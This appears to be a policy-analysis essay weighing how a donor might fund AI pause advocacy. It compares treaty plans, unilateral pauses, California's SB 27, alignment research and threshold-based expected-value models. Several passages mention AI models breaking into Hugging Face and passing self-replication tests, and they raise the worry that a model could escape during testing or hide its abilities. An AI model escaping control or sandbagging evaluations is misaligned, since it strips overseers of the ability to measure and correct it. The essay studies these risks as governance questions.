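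MIRI's own researchers agree that a pause by one country would not last. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a US pause might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the US and China without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

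Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gives an example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) where a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Two countries can each rush towards superintelligence or go slowly. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if your rival does (perhaps because the rival is less careful), and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect your rival to rush, you do better by rushing too, since 50% is lower than 60% and you also get the world order you prefer. If you expect your rival to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you should probably hold back as well.

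Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the other to leave. With these invented numbers, one country stopping alone makes things worse, but both stopping makes them much better. This supports settling a plan for China's participation before pushing Washington to stop. Carlsmith draws a more hopeful lesson, that neither side needs to be forced to cooperate if each believes the other will. Assuming that China will defect can therefore help cause it to defect, and a credible offer to stop can make cooperation more likely. He adds that this reasoning fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because that government will rush whatever the other does.

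### What a worked-out plan contains

Two groups have described in detail what governments would have to do. MIRI's draft agreement, written by Scher and colleagues, is close to a full halt on AI development. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of the arithmetic involved) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow. People could still use existing models. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Since better algorithms can make up for fewer chips, the agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, relying on interviews and whistleblowers to detect such research.

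The other plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls "the least bad plan we currently know of". In this scenario, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries declare their computing infrastructure, pause all new training and negotiate, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Training then resumes under a joint regime in which frontier companies publish their algorithms.

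Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, explains the later stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, both countries would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of top human geniuses, keep those systems in data centres built to contain them, and put them to work on alignment. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that the parties should act in advance to make computing power easier to control if the deal broke down.

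| Part of the strategy | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | All new training at first, then anything above a rising ceiling |
| Who takes part | A US–China council at first, then as many countries as possible | The US and China, with other countries as near-observers |
| How the parties check | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews and whistleblowers | Mutual audits of data centres that hold an estimated 98.5% of existing chips |
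| When it ends | When developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly after decades | In stages, with superintelligence in about 2040 |
| What happens if someone refuses or leaves | Sanctions, export controls and, if needed, disruption of the offending project | Precautions that make chips easier to control after a breakdown |

The plans differ most on how long to wait. Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the agreement collapses. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Hidden chips are another reason to hurry. The AI Futures Project expects a country could conceal about 1.5% of its computing power, and a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with that much.

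That estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Carlsmith uses a 2024 finding that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a hidden project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so the two-year figure could be anything from about 17 months to almost four years. At the eight-month rate, a project with 1.5% of the leader's computing power would need about four years. The AI Futures Project's figure is longer partly because it refers to a later event than catching up, and partly because Plan A is meant to slow research on algorithms.

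Carlsmith thinks limits on computing power could hold for at least a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years for alignment research. He doubts the limits could hold for decades. Governments can find a data centre the size of a town, but they would need frightening levels of surveillance to be sure that nobody was working on better algorithms.

Carlsmith also describes a problem that a bare call to stop does not address. A pause is supposed to give time for safety research, and at some point somebody has to approve the next step. Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a regulator whose staff keep its secrets, as aircraft makers do. Rival countries have no neutral regulator. If American companies had to show their methods to an international body with Chinese staff, the US would assume that China had them the next day, and any secret Chinese project would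 benefit. Plan A avoids this by having the companies publish their algorithms, but the leading country then gives up its lead in algorithms, and hidden projects get the new methods too. MIRI's agreement approves very little, so it largely avoids the problem.

Even people who like detailed plans have not agreed on one. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that Plan A lets researchers keep sharing ideas, one of which might make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. He wanted publishing AI research to be banned, with penalties. The project replied that Plan S, its name for a much longer shutdown, "might even be better than Plan A". Another reader preferred strict limits on the supply of chips, which he thought could allow another 15 to 30 years in many scenarios even if algorithms kept improving. Waiting for agreement on all this could take years. But both written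 plans begin by halting large new training runs, so an advocate can press for that step without choosing between them.

In 2023, a donor could have funded the first serious draft of a pause treaty. A draft funded in 2026 would be the third or fourth, and is probably worth less. Her $100,000 would be better spent on verification technology. Alexander expects the tools for monitoring data centres to take one or two years to finish, and has recommended grants to organisations building them.

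Neither plan has the political support it needs. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the main criticisms of Plan A, starting with the objections that America would never do it and that China would never do it. Alexander answers with the economist Milton Friedman's argument that political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. PauseAI gives almost the same reason for building a movement early. If pressure and plans are complements, additional pressure is more valuable now that two detailed plans exist than it was in 2023.

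### Ending a pause

A campaign could also win a policy that goes too far. Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch, argued in 2023 that calls for regulation would get stronger as AI improved, and that an indefinite pause might go from seeming absurd to being mainstream, especially if effective altruists pushed for it. He accepted that a long pause would give people more time for safety research, but thought that enforcing one could require something like a worldwide police power and that it would deny people the benefits of advanced AI while it lasted. He was right that the demands would grow, as the October 2025 statement on superintelligence showed.

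A newer version of this worry is about money. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that only steadily cheaper chips and rapidly growing investment drive AI progress. Investment depends on momentum and market mood. A pause would break the momentum and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little funding or progress, after which only the slow improvement of chips would remain. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

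Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, rejects both parts of this argument. She calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" beside those of under-regulation, and expects that badly designed rules would mostly slow AI by accident, which she considers a smaller problem than failing to slow it. She also sees little risk that AI would stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames because he might never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as useful as they believe, later generations are unlikely to forget about it.

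Grace is more convincing here. Even if wolajacy is right about investors, chips would keep getting cheaper, so the cost of restarting would fall every year. Cheaper chips are also why the AI Futures Project fears that an agreement will become unenforceable. Critics sometimes predict both that developers would evade a pause within a few years and that nobody could ever end it, but the two are unlikely to be true of the same pause. Grace's reply does not, however, address the weak executive order that worried Karnofsky. The problem with that order would be that it stops careful companies and leaves the others alone, not that it slows AI too much.

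Carlsmith estimates how long a well-run pause would remain worthwhile. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion, die each year. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics, at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. For instance, if the first year of a pause cut the risk from 20% to 17%, that year would clearly be worthwhile, but the twentieth might not be.

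This makes Carlsmith wary of end conditions that set an absolute standard, such as a formal proof of safety or a near-complete scientific consensus. The October 2025 statement included such conditions but did not specify who would decide when they were met. Carlsmith thinks a permanent ban would be a serious mistake, but he does not expect one, because real restrictions will be too leaky to last. An advocate could address much of the concern about overshooting by including a review date in the demand and naming who would conduct the review. This takes a paragraph in a bill and does not require a complete strategy.

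### Planning for no global pause

Most people who support a global pause expect not to get one, so it matters what their campaign does to the world in which it fails. Alexander took up this question in autumn 2026 in *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition. It covers three demands:

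- AI companies that take alignment seriously must stop, whether or not their competitors do.
- Employees of those companies who take it seriously should resign, even if they work on alignment.
- A country that takes it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects China or others to continue.

Alexander objects that these demands come "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". He still supports a global pause, and he calls any plan that aims for one Plan A, a broader use of the term than the AI Futures Project's. Plan C is the fallback if those plans fail. In Buterin's summary, the safety-minded companies widen their lead over the others and pause together just before AI becomes dangerous. They then put everything into making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before their rivals catch up. This closely resembles the "surgical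 pause" that Alexander described in 2023.

As Mowshowitz reconstructs it, Alexander argues that Plan A is the best option but probably won't happen, so Plan C worked in a large share of the futures that go well. On this argument, advocates should pursue Plan A while protecting Plan C, because if the most careful companies stop alone, or their most careful staff leave, nobody suitable will hold the lead that Plan C needs.

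Suppose, using invented numbers, that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would avert catastrophe 90% of the time, and that without a pause, Plan C would avert it 30% of the time. The total chance of a good outcome is then 36%, and three-quarters of it comes from Plan C. If a campaign raises the chance of a pause to 12%, it is worth running only if it lowers Plan C's success rate by less than about 1.4 percentage points. So a small amount of damage to the fallback could cancel a real political success, but a campaign that does no such damage is plainly good. Nobody has measured how much a campaign would change the chance of a pause or the success rate of Plan C.

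Mowshowitz calls this Alexander's strongest point and accepts that SURA would hurt Plan C if every careful company and employee followed it, but he denies that this settles how an advocate should use the next unit of effort. He argues that the world should pursue both plans but one person or group need not, and that a few more resignations or a little more public alarm would be very different from every careful company withdrawing. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, though he says the direction is unclear. Alexander may well be right about what would happen if everyone followed SURA, but a donor is deciding about a much smaller change.

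The value of the fallback is also in doubt. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes Anthropic is in effect following something like Plan C and expects it to end up with a lead of less than a month. A company can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, so that would leave very little time for alignment research. Buterin also objects on moral grounds. He thinks, with only medium confidence, that Plan C amounts in practice to racing, since its first step is to build powerful AI as fast as possible because "we are the good guys", and every competitor can tell itself the same thing. Alexander replies, in a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), that his first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, followed by a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree on one.

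Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander criticized a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company announce a halt to its capability research, define the halt by its own teams and projects, and invite others to join and tighten the definition. Its researchers would move to alignment and products. If the pause did not lead others to pause, the company would resume training, so the plan has both an end condition and a fallback. It could begin without a treaty or inspectors.

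Irving does not think companies would find it easier to promise to stop if others do, because they would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about their competitors, which companies seldom do. His own proposal has a similar weakness. The company that stops would have to decide when the others have failed to follow, while losing money every week it waits. Setting a fixed date for the decision would help, as would having an outside judge make it.

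The AI Futures Project, which wrote the most detailed plan, doesn't want governments to wait for every part of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the US is serious. The US should then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or a longer shutdown. It should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing, while it works to slow China down. An advocate who adopted this sequence could demand a pause today and still explain what the US should do if China refuses.

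Carlsmith has catalogued more gaps in existing plans than most, but he doesn't treat them as a reason to hold back effort either. He worries that restraining AI development could concentrate power in one government or project, or give authoritarian states an advantage, and he wants advocates to admit this. But he thinks many kinds of restraint, including ambitious international ones, deserve serious effort now, because he judges them by "the expected value of marginal effort, not the overall probability of success". By the same standard, he disagrees with advocates who would abandon technical alignment work and put everything into a ban.

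## The case for spending the next unit of effort elsewhere

A donor can decide how to spend $100,000 by the expected value of marginal effort, as Carlsmith does, and still choose not to fund a campaign for a general pause. Some people would prefer that she support a narrower demand. Others would keep the demand but direct it at companies or California, which could act sooner, and others would fund more alignment research. Each preference depends on a factual claim, and some of those claims have become less plausible since 2023.

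### A pause only when tests show danger

In a September 2023 online debate about pausing, a researcher at a major AI company argued for a different demand, a conditional pause that would begin once standard tests showed a model to be too risky and end only when the developer had shown that the risk would not arise. The main alternative at the time was a ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4. The researcher was fairly confident that the conditional pause was better, and somewhat less confident that advocates should not try to build public pressure for a pause.

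A conditional pause would start later, when safety teams would have stronger models to study. It would probably also last longer, because the evidence of danger would be clearer. Companies would not have to give up anything they were already doing, and most people can accept the principle that nobody should build a very dangerous system. The researcher admitted that an unconditional pause is easier to explain, which matters when a public campaign can convey only "about five words". The researcher also tentatively thought that a lasting worldwide ban on both research and training would be better still, but set it aside as unrealistic.

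The researcher objected to public pressure because it would lead companies to do safety work that looks good to the public. In the extreme case, they might replace their safety teams with compliance and public relations staff. The researcher believed that the best alignment research happened inside the companies, and considered this reason enough to oppose a public campaign. The researcher also worried that if the public turned against, for example, training AI with human feedback, politicians might regulate that method heavily, and companies might switch to recursive self-improvement, which would probably be much more dangerous. The researcher preferred advocacy aimed directly at companies, the research community and policymakers.

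Much of the case for waiting no longer holds. Researchers now have far stronger models to study, as Buterin pointed out. The 2023 proposal suggested, as an example, triggering a pause when a model could complete 10 of 12 tasks in an early test of whether an AI could copy itself and keep running without help, though the researcher wanted a somewhat higher bar. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face would very probably have passed the original test, and perhaps a harder one. Under the proposed rule, OpenAI would then have had to pause until it could show that its safeguards were good enough. Someone who favoured a conditional pause in 2023 could therefore support a pause today without changing their mind.

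Other participants doubted that tests would give enough warning, because a model might escape during testing or hide its abilities, or a rival might soon reach the same level with better algorithms. The researcher thought the chance of a model escaping or hiding its abilities before it passed the 10 tasks was negligible. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't refute this, because the trigger would have been reached earlier. But no law contained such a trigger, and OpenAI was judging for itself whether it had met its own threshold. One participant had warned that it is risky to start organising a pause only when the tests show danger, because persuading thousands of employees and several governments takes a long time.

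The researcher also trusted the leading companies not to game the rules, partly because OpenAI had promised a large effort to control superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team behind that effort in 2024. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the signatories of an open letter accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

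The fear that companies would put appearances first may still be right. But advocates can no longer keep AI out of public controversy, since candidates already campaign on it. Grace thinks that involving the public is "not very dangerous" and that some of her colleagues treat the public like a wild god they might wake. If she is right, a public campaign would do much less harm than the researcher feared.

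### Whether a pause campaign is bad politics

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects a pause campaign to help pass the wrong kind of pause. In his essay *Press Play To Continue*, he argued that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose the moratorium on data centres proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. He thinks a pause appeals to the radical wings of both parties but not to the centre. If one did pass, he expects it to come from general hostility to AI, and to lack an international agreement, export controls and limits on what companies run internally. He would ask for transparency rules first, then outside audits, then narrow measures for whatever risks remain.

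Leicht also thinks AI development is going fairly well, because there is little unused computing power that could cause a sudden jump in capabilities, several developers compete, and democracies control the supply of chips. He thinks a pause would leave to chance how AI develops afterward, and he expects the result to be worse.

In a point-by-point reply to Leicht, a supporter of a pause called it "silly" to compare a pause to a new draw, because the purpose of a pause is to gain time to improve the situation. The supporter argued that competition between developers drives the race, and that it hardly matters who controls the chips if the race ends in extinction. The supporter also asked what Leicht would do if an audit found that a model was too dangerous to build, and expected national security officials to oppose a unilateral pause and the president to veto it or negotiate an international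 one.

Leicht conceded that he had not developed the comparison with a new draw very well, but he defended it. He argued that a pause would frighten investors and scatter some of the computing power, while everyone would still know that advanced AI was possible. Determined groups would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ones designed to escape a pause movement's notice, and these might need fewer chips from democratic countries.

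Leicht also found the critic's prediction about national security officials too specific, because it requires them to be strong enough to delay a popular pause for months or years while diplomats negotiate, yet unable or unwilling to block it. He agreed that an anti-AI movement was coming whatever safety advocates did, but he didn't want them to attach the extinction argument to it. He thought they could help make the movement popular but couldn't get it to adopt difficult demands such as an international agreement.

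The critic replied that it is suspicious to assume safety advocates have enough influence to do damage but too little to shape the result. "Pause AI" is also an obvious idea, and other people would spread it anyway. That defends the campaign against the charge of doing harm, but it also weakens the case for funding it, because a donor's $100,000 would add less to the idea's popularity. The donation would have to be justified by improvements to the terms of the pause.

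The moratorium bill is some evidence against Leicht, because somebody got export controls into a popular anti-AI proposal. According to Sanders's office, the bill would ban exports of advanced American AI chips to countries without comparable protections, including protections against existential risk. But the ban would not stop China from making its own chips, and it falls far short of a treaty with inspections.

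The public also seems more supportive of a pause than Leicht suggests, although regulation is more popular. A 2023 survey estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it, while 70% wanted AI regulated and 21% did not. Hashim and Irwin reported that by the 2026 election campaign, an industry-backed committee that had started with more than $100 million to discourage regulation had gone a quarter without a new donation. The committee's troubles show that voters want rules for AI, but they are weaker evidence about whether centrist politicians would vote for a halt.

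Leicht's ranking therefore depends mostly on how well safety advocates can influence the details of a popular bill. His main reason for staying away no longer applies if they can keep export controls in the moratorium and add a path to an international agreement, but he will look right if lawmakers drop those provisions to win votes. His preferred sequence of transparency, audits and narrow measures could itself take years if each step has to wait for the one before.

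### An audience that can act before the deadline

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), Nikola Jurkovic, who has led workshops on planning for short timelines, argues that advocates may not have years to act. He wrote in mid-November that superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows its development. He expects AI to automate and greatly speed up AI research during 2027. If the leading company then fails to solve alignment, he thinks avoiding a catastrophe would often require a pause or drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months of when he wrote.

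He bases this largely on an assessment by METR, an evaluation group, of how much AI has accelerated research at Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compared its findings with *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario of very fast progress, and found that the scenario doesn't reach the current speedup until around March 2027. AI progress seems to be a few months ahead of a forecast many people considered extreme.

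Jurkovic still wants a pause or something close to it. He disagrees with general pause campaigns about whom to ask, and recommends three kinds of work to people without technical skills:

- They could press AI companies to slow down without waiting for a government.
- They could lobby California for a law or an executive order.
- They could lobby Congress or the White House, but only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in happens within six months.

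He thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are working on plans that will produce results too late. He suggests that people with technical skills who work outside the AI companies investigate incidents and measure both AI progress and how the companies use their computing power. A pause would require those measurements. Some people should still work on alignment in case superintelligence arrives soon.

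A deadline can change which campaign is best. Suppose that pressing companies would take effect in six months and do one unit of good, while a campaign for a federal law would take two years and do five. Without a deadline, the federal campaign is five times as good. If the deadline is certain to come in a year, the federal campaign does no good because the law would arrive too late, even if increasing returns made its benefit ten times larger.

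But nobody knows the deadline with certainty. Say there is a 90% chance that six months is soon enough. The expected value of the company campaign is then 0.9, and the federal campaign beats it if there is more than an 18% chance that two years is soon enough. So an early median forecast is not enough to justify Jurkovic's ranking, which also requires either that the quick routes do nearly as much good as the slow ones, or that the slow ones are very likely to miss the deadline.

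Other forecasts leave more time. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current path, according to Hashim and colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told a Senate subcommittee that he would guess a 50% chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Neither forecast would justify treating a two-year plan as worthless.

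Jurkovic's own forecast has also moved a lot. His earlier essay, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most work, would arrive in 2027. In a note added to the essay in February 2026, he moved his median to the end of 2029. In another note that November, after the METR assessment, he moved it back to about the end of 2027. An organisation that rebuilt its plans each time would have switched to slower work after the first note and abandoned it after the second. A sensible donor would give some weight to the later dates too, especially for work that would be hard to restart.

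Under Jurkovic's argument, a donation that pays for PauseAI's long-term growth would rank low. Fournes expected that ten times the resources would produce a large, effective movement within two years, which could be a year too late. PauseAI's existing volunteers could still put pressure on companies.

Trying to influence companies directly is, in theory, the quickest route. Some Anthropic employees have asked whether the company should stop training better frontier models even if its competitors continue. Amodei rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists, according to a New York Times article that Hashim and colleagues quote. The journalist Kelsey Piper calls it "a terrible plan" to give up on legislation and rely on persuading companies. Dan Hendrycks, who signed the letter criticising Anthropic, said that several safety groups privately agreed with it but feared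 losing relationships or funding. Advocates who depend on friendly access to a company may find it hard to press that company to stop.

California looks more promising. On November 18 a report commissioned by its governor recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on the recommendations with the legislature in January. Hashim and colleagues think states may offer the best chance of fast action, though they think the odds of a federal law are far from zero.

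The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, now numbered SB 27, closely fits Jurkovic's timetable. Its limits would begin on April 1, 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). The bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill and advised one of its sponsoring organisations, so they are not neutral.

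If Jurkovic is right about the deadline, the donor should probably spend her $100,000 supporting a bill like SB 27. That conclusion would be weaker if evidence showed that AI research is speeding up less than METR found, or if the bill stalled in the spring. A severe incident would make Congress a higher priority. The statistician Nate Silver thinks, with medium confidence, that one major AI disruption to banking or aviation could rapidly change which policies seem possible.

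### Alignment research or slowing AI

Jurkovic leaves some room for technical work on alignment. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Seth Herd and cousin_it, 2026) compares that work directly with efforts to slow AI. Herd works on alignment, and cousin_it is a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place. They exchanged statements in private and revised them until both were satisfied. They say they convinced each other on many points and ended up much closer together, but they published only the final versions, so readers cannot see who conceded what.

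Herd had earlier connected the choice to how likely people think catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at about 99% will try to shut down AI research even if they expect to fail, because every alternative looks worse to them. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd found such pessimism odd, since Christiano and Rohin Shah, another long-standing alignment researcher, know the same arguments and are much less pessimistic. Herd also worried that people with different estimates would cancel out each other's public messages.

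The final statements are closer together. Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026) summarises them, though Barlark is a satirical site written by an AI and may have details wrong. In its account, cousin_it thinks activism to slow AI is undervalued because AI companies move faster than the society that has to respond to them. cousin_it's model is Ralph Nader, who made cars safer without working on car technology. But cousin_it asks only for some money to move at the margin. Herd replies that the answer depends on the project, and offers simple mathematical models and a spreadsheet for readers' own estimates. Both recommend work on alignment and on slowing AI, along with better ways of choosing between them.

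A simple way to compare alignment research with campaigning for a delay is to count the years of research each adds. One more researcher who works for *n* years before superintelligence arrives adds *n* years. A campaign that delays superintelligence by *m* years while *p* people do alignment research adds *m* × *p* years, so the campaign adds more when *m* × *p* is greater than *n*.

If there are 600 technical researchers, roughly McAleese's count, and a $100,000 grant pays for one more for a year, a campaign with the same money would need to delay AI by about 15 hours in expectation to match the grant. It could do this by raising the chance of a one-year pause by about 0.17 percentage points. If the added researcher were ten times as productive as the average, the required delay would be about six days. Even delays this short may be hard to achieve, because $100,000 is tiny compared with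 the forces pushing AI forward.

*Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* makes a similar point with older figures. Doubling the time until superintelligence would probably help alignment more than doubling the field's funding, but doubling the funding would be easier. Philanthropists and companies were spending $100 million to $200 million a year on AI safety, while four technology companies were spending $235 billion a year on infrastructure, mostly for AI.

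Barlark says Herd's top priority is to find out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems. The answer affects the choice between funding alignment research and trying to slow AI less than one might expect, because if current research transfers badly, both an extra researcher and the extra research time from a delay are worth less. A delay would still have other benefits, such as giving governments time to prepare, so poor transfer would favour slowing AI. Good transfer would favour research only where the next grant for slowing AI would buy less than the break-even delay.

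The two also discussed whether some alignment work does harm by hiding signs of misalignment, since people who see fewer small failures might take the danger less seriously. But delaying this work until the failures appear means betting that there will be enough time to do it afterwards. They also discussed resignations, which Alexander (2026) covers in *Against SURA*. One suggestion was that fewer than 5% of alignment staff should quit loudly, and a larger share of the people who make models more capable, but not every worried employee, because then only the optimists would remain.

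| Position | Preferred next unit of effort | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company researcher, in 2023 | Direct advocacy to companies, researchers and policymakers, for a conditional pause | Tests will trigger a stop in time, and public pressure would make safety work worse |
| Leicht | Transparency rules, then outside audits | Safety advocates can make a pause popular but cannot control its terms |
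| Jurkovic | Pressure on companies and California, and on Congress after a severe incident | Only a slowdown within about a year will come in time |
| cousin_it | Some money moved towards activism to slow AI | Activism buys enough delay to be worth more than the research it displaces |
| Herd | The most promising projects of either kind, and work on whether alignment results carry over to superhuman AI | Projects differ more within each kind of work than the two kinds differ on average |

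## Expected value when a policy either passes or fails

Leicht, Jurkovic, Herd and cousin_it would spend the donor's $100,000 differently, but each has to estimate how much a small gift changes the chance of an all-or-nothing outcome. A small gift can still matter when nobody knows where the threshold lies, and a simple model shows how much.

### What one more unit adds

Call the threshold *T*, the total effort at which the policy passes, and call the effort that advocates spend *e*. An advocate doesn't know *T*, but she can say how likely she thinks each value is. F(*e*) is the probability that *T* is no higher than *e*, which is also the chance that the policy passes when total effort is *e*. One more unit makes the difference only if *T* lies between *e* and *e* + 1. The chance of that is F(*e* + 1) − F(*e*), which is close to *f*(*e*), the height of the advocate's probability curve at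 *e*. If passing the policy would do an amount of good *V*, then:

value of the next unit ≈ *V* × *f*(*e*)

The outcome comes all at once, but the chance of it rises gradually, and each unit is worth something wherever the threshold might lie.

Broi makes the same point in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*. When a law either passes or fails, the contribution that reaches the threshold has far more effect than the ones before it. But donors don't know which contribution that will be, so the expected return on each further contribution need not increase. His example is Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, which already had a great deal of money. One more donor could expect to raise her chance of winning slightly, and ten donors by about ten times as much, or somewhat less.

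Whether expected returns rise or fall depends on the shape of the advocate's curve. Suppose a unit is $100,000, the donor's whole gift. Pause campaigns have spent 40 units, or $4 million, about what the pause groups spend in a year. The advocate's best guess is that a pause would take 100 units. Her uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 20, so she is about 95% sure the threshold lies between 60 and 140. These numbers are invented, and a real pause might take $10 million or $10 billion. The table also shows a less confident advocate with the same best guess and a standard deviation of 60.

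| Total effort | Chance of passing (SD 20) | Next unit adds (SD 20) | Chance of passing (SD 60) | Next unit adds (SD 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1% | 0.02 points | 16% | 0.40 points |
| 60 | 2% | 0.27 points | 25% | 0.53 points |
| 80 | 16% | 1.2 points | 37% | 0.63 points |
| 100 | 50% | 2.0 points | 50% | 0.66 points |
| 120 | 84% | 1.2 points | 63% | 0.63 points |

For both advocates, returns increase up to 100 units of effort and diminish after that. The confident advocate thinks a unit at 80 adds about 55 times as much expected value as a unit at 40, while the less confident one thinks it adds about one and a half times as much.

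### Judging one unit or a whole campaign

Suppose the confident advocate could fund the campaign from 40 units to 100. The chance of a pause would rise by about 50 percentage points, an average of 0.83 points per unit, which is about 37 times what the first unit adds. If her best alternative were worth the equivalent of 0.5 points per unit, she would reject the first unit alone but accept the block of 60. A funder who starts with one unit, and continues only if that unit looks worthwhile by itself, will turn down a campaign worth funding.

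Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, call a version of this mistake "myopic marginalism". They describe a farmer whose field is littered with lumps of hardened magma that each take two people to lift. The first worker she hires can't move any of them alone. If she concludes that a second worker would also move nothing, she won't hire one, and the lumps will stay in the field. Côté and Steuwer think charity evaluators reason like this farmer when they measure what the latest dollars achieved and assume that the next dollar will achieve the same. An evaluator who looked at the first 40 units of the pause campaign would find that they had achieved nothing.

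The formula *V* × *f*(*e*) avoids part of this mistake because it depends on where the threshold might be, not on what the campaign has already won, but it gives the value of only one unit. An advocate who can pay for many units, or who expects other donors to pay for them, has to compare whole campaigns. In the example, the campaign with the best average return runs to about 123 units and adds a little over one point per unit. Stopping at 100 would leave some of the most productive units unfunded.

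Côté and Steuwer admit that tipping points are hard to estimate. Footbinding lasted for a thousand years in China and ended within a generation once enough families had given it up, but no other country had practised it, so nobody could have worked out from earlier cases how many families that would take. A pause in AI development has no close precedent either. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends a campaign by appealing to its threshold, because at 40 units, a campaign that needs 60 more looks the same as one that can never succeed.

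Suppose the confident advocate starts with a probability of one half that no amount of pressure would produce a pause, and that her curve is still centred on 100 units if a pause is possible. If 40 units fail, that probability barely changes, because she expected 40 units to fail in either case. If 100 units fail, it rises to two thirds. The failure of a small campaign is therefore weak evidence that a large one would fail, but a funder who pays for the large one should decide beforehand what result would make her stop. Partial results, such as the number of legislators who have signed on, could help her decide much sooner.

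Increasing returns can make it sensible to gamble. A donor with $3 million, or 30 units, could take the campaign from 40 to 70, which adds about 6.5 points. If she first bet the money on a fair coin toss at double or nothing, she would have an even chance of adding 50 points, for an average gain of 25 points. Donor lotteries apply the same idea. Several people pool their gifts, and one of them, drawn at random with odds proportional to what each put in, directs the whole pot. Donors can also save up, which is slower. Broi notes that a donor facing a threshold may do better to save until she can reach it, whereas a donor who always takes the best available opportunity has no reason to wait. Waiting is less attractive if Jurkovic is right that advocates have about a year.

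### Uncertainty about the threshold

At 40 units, the less confident advocate thinks the next unit is worth about 18 times what the confident one does, because she allows a good chance that the threshold is close by. She also gains much less by funding the whole block. Moving from 40 to 100 units adds 34 points, or 0.57 per unit, which is only 1.4 times what the next unit alone adds. If she knows that 40 units have failed, she can rule out every threshold below that, and the next unit adds 0.48 points instead of 0.40.

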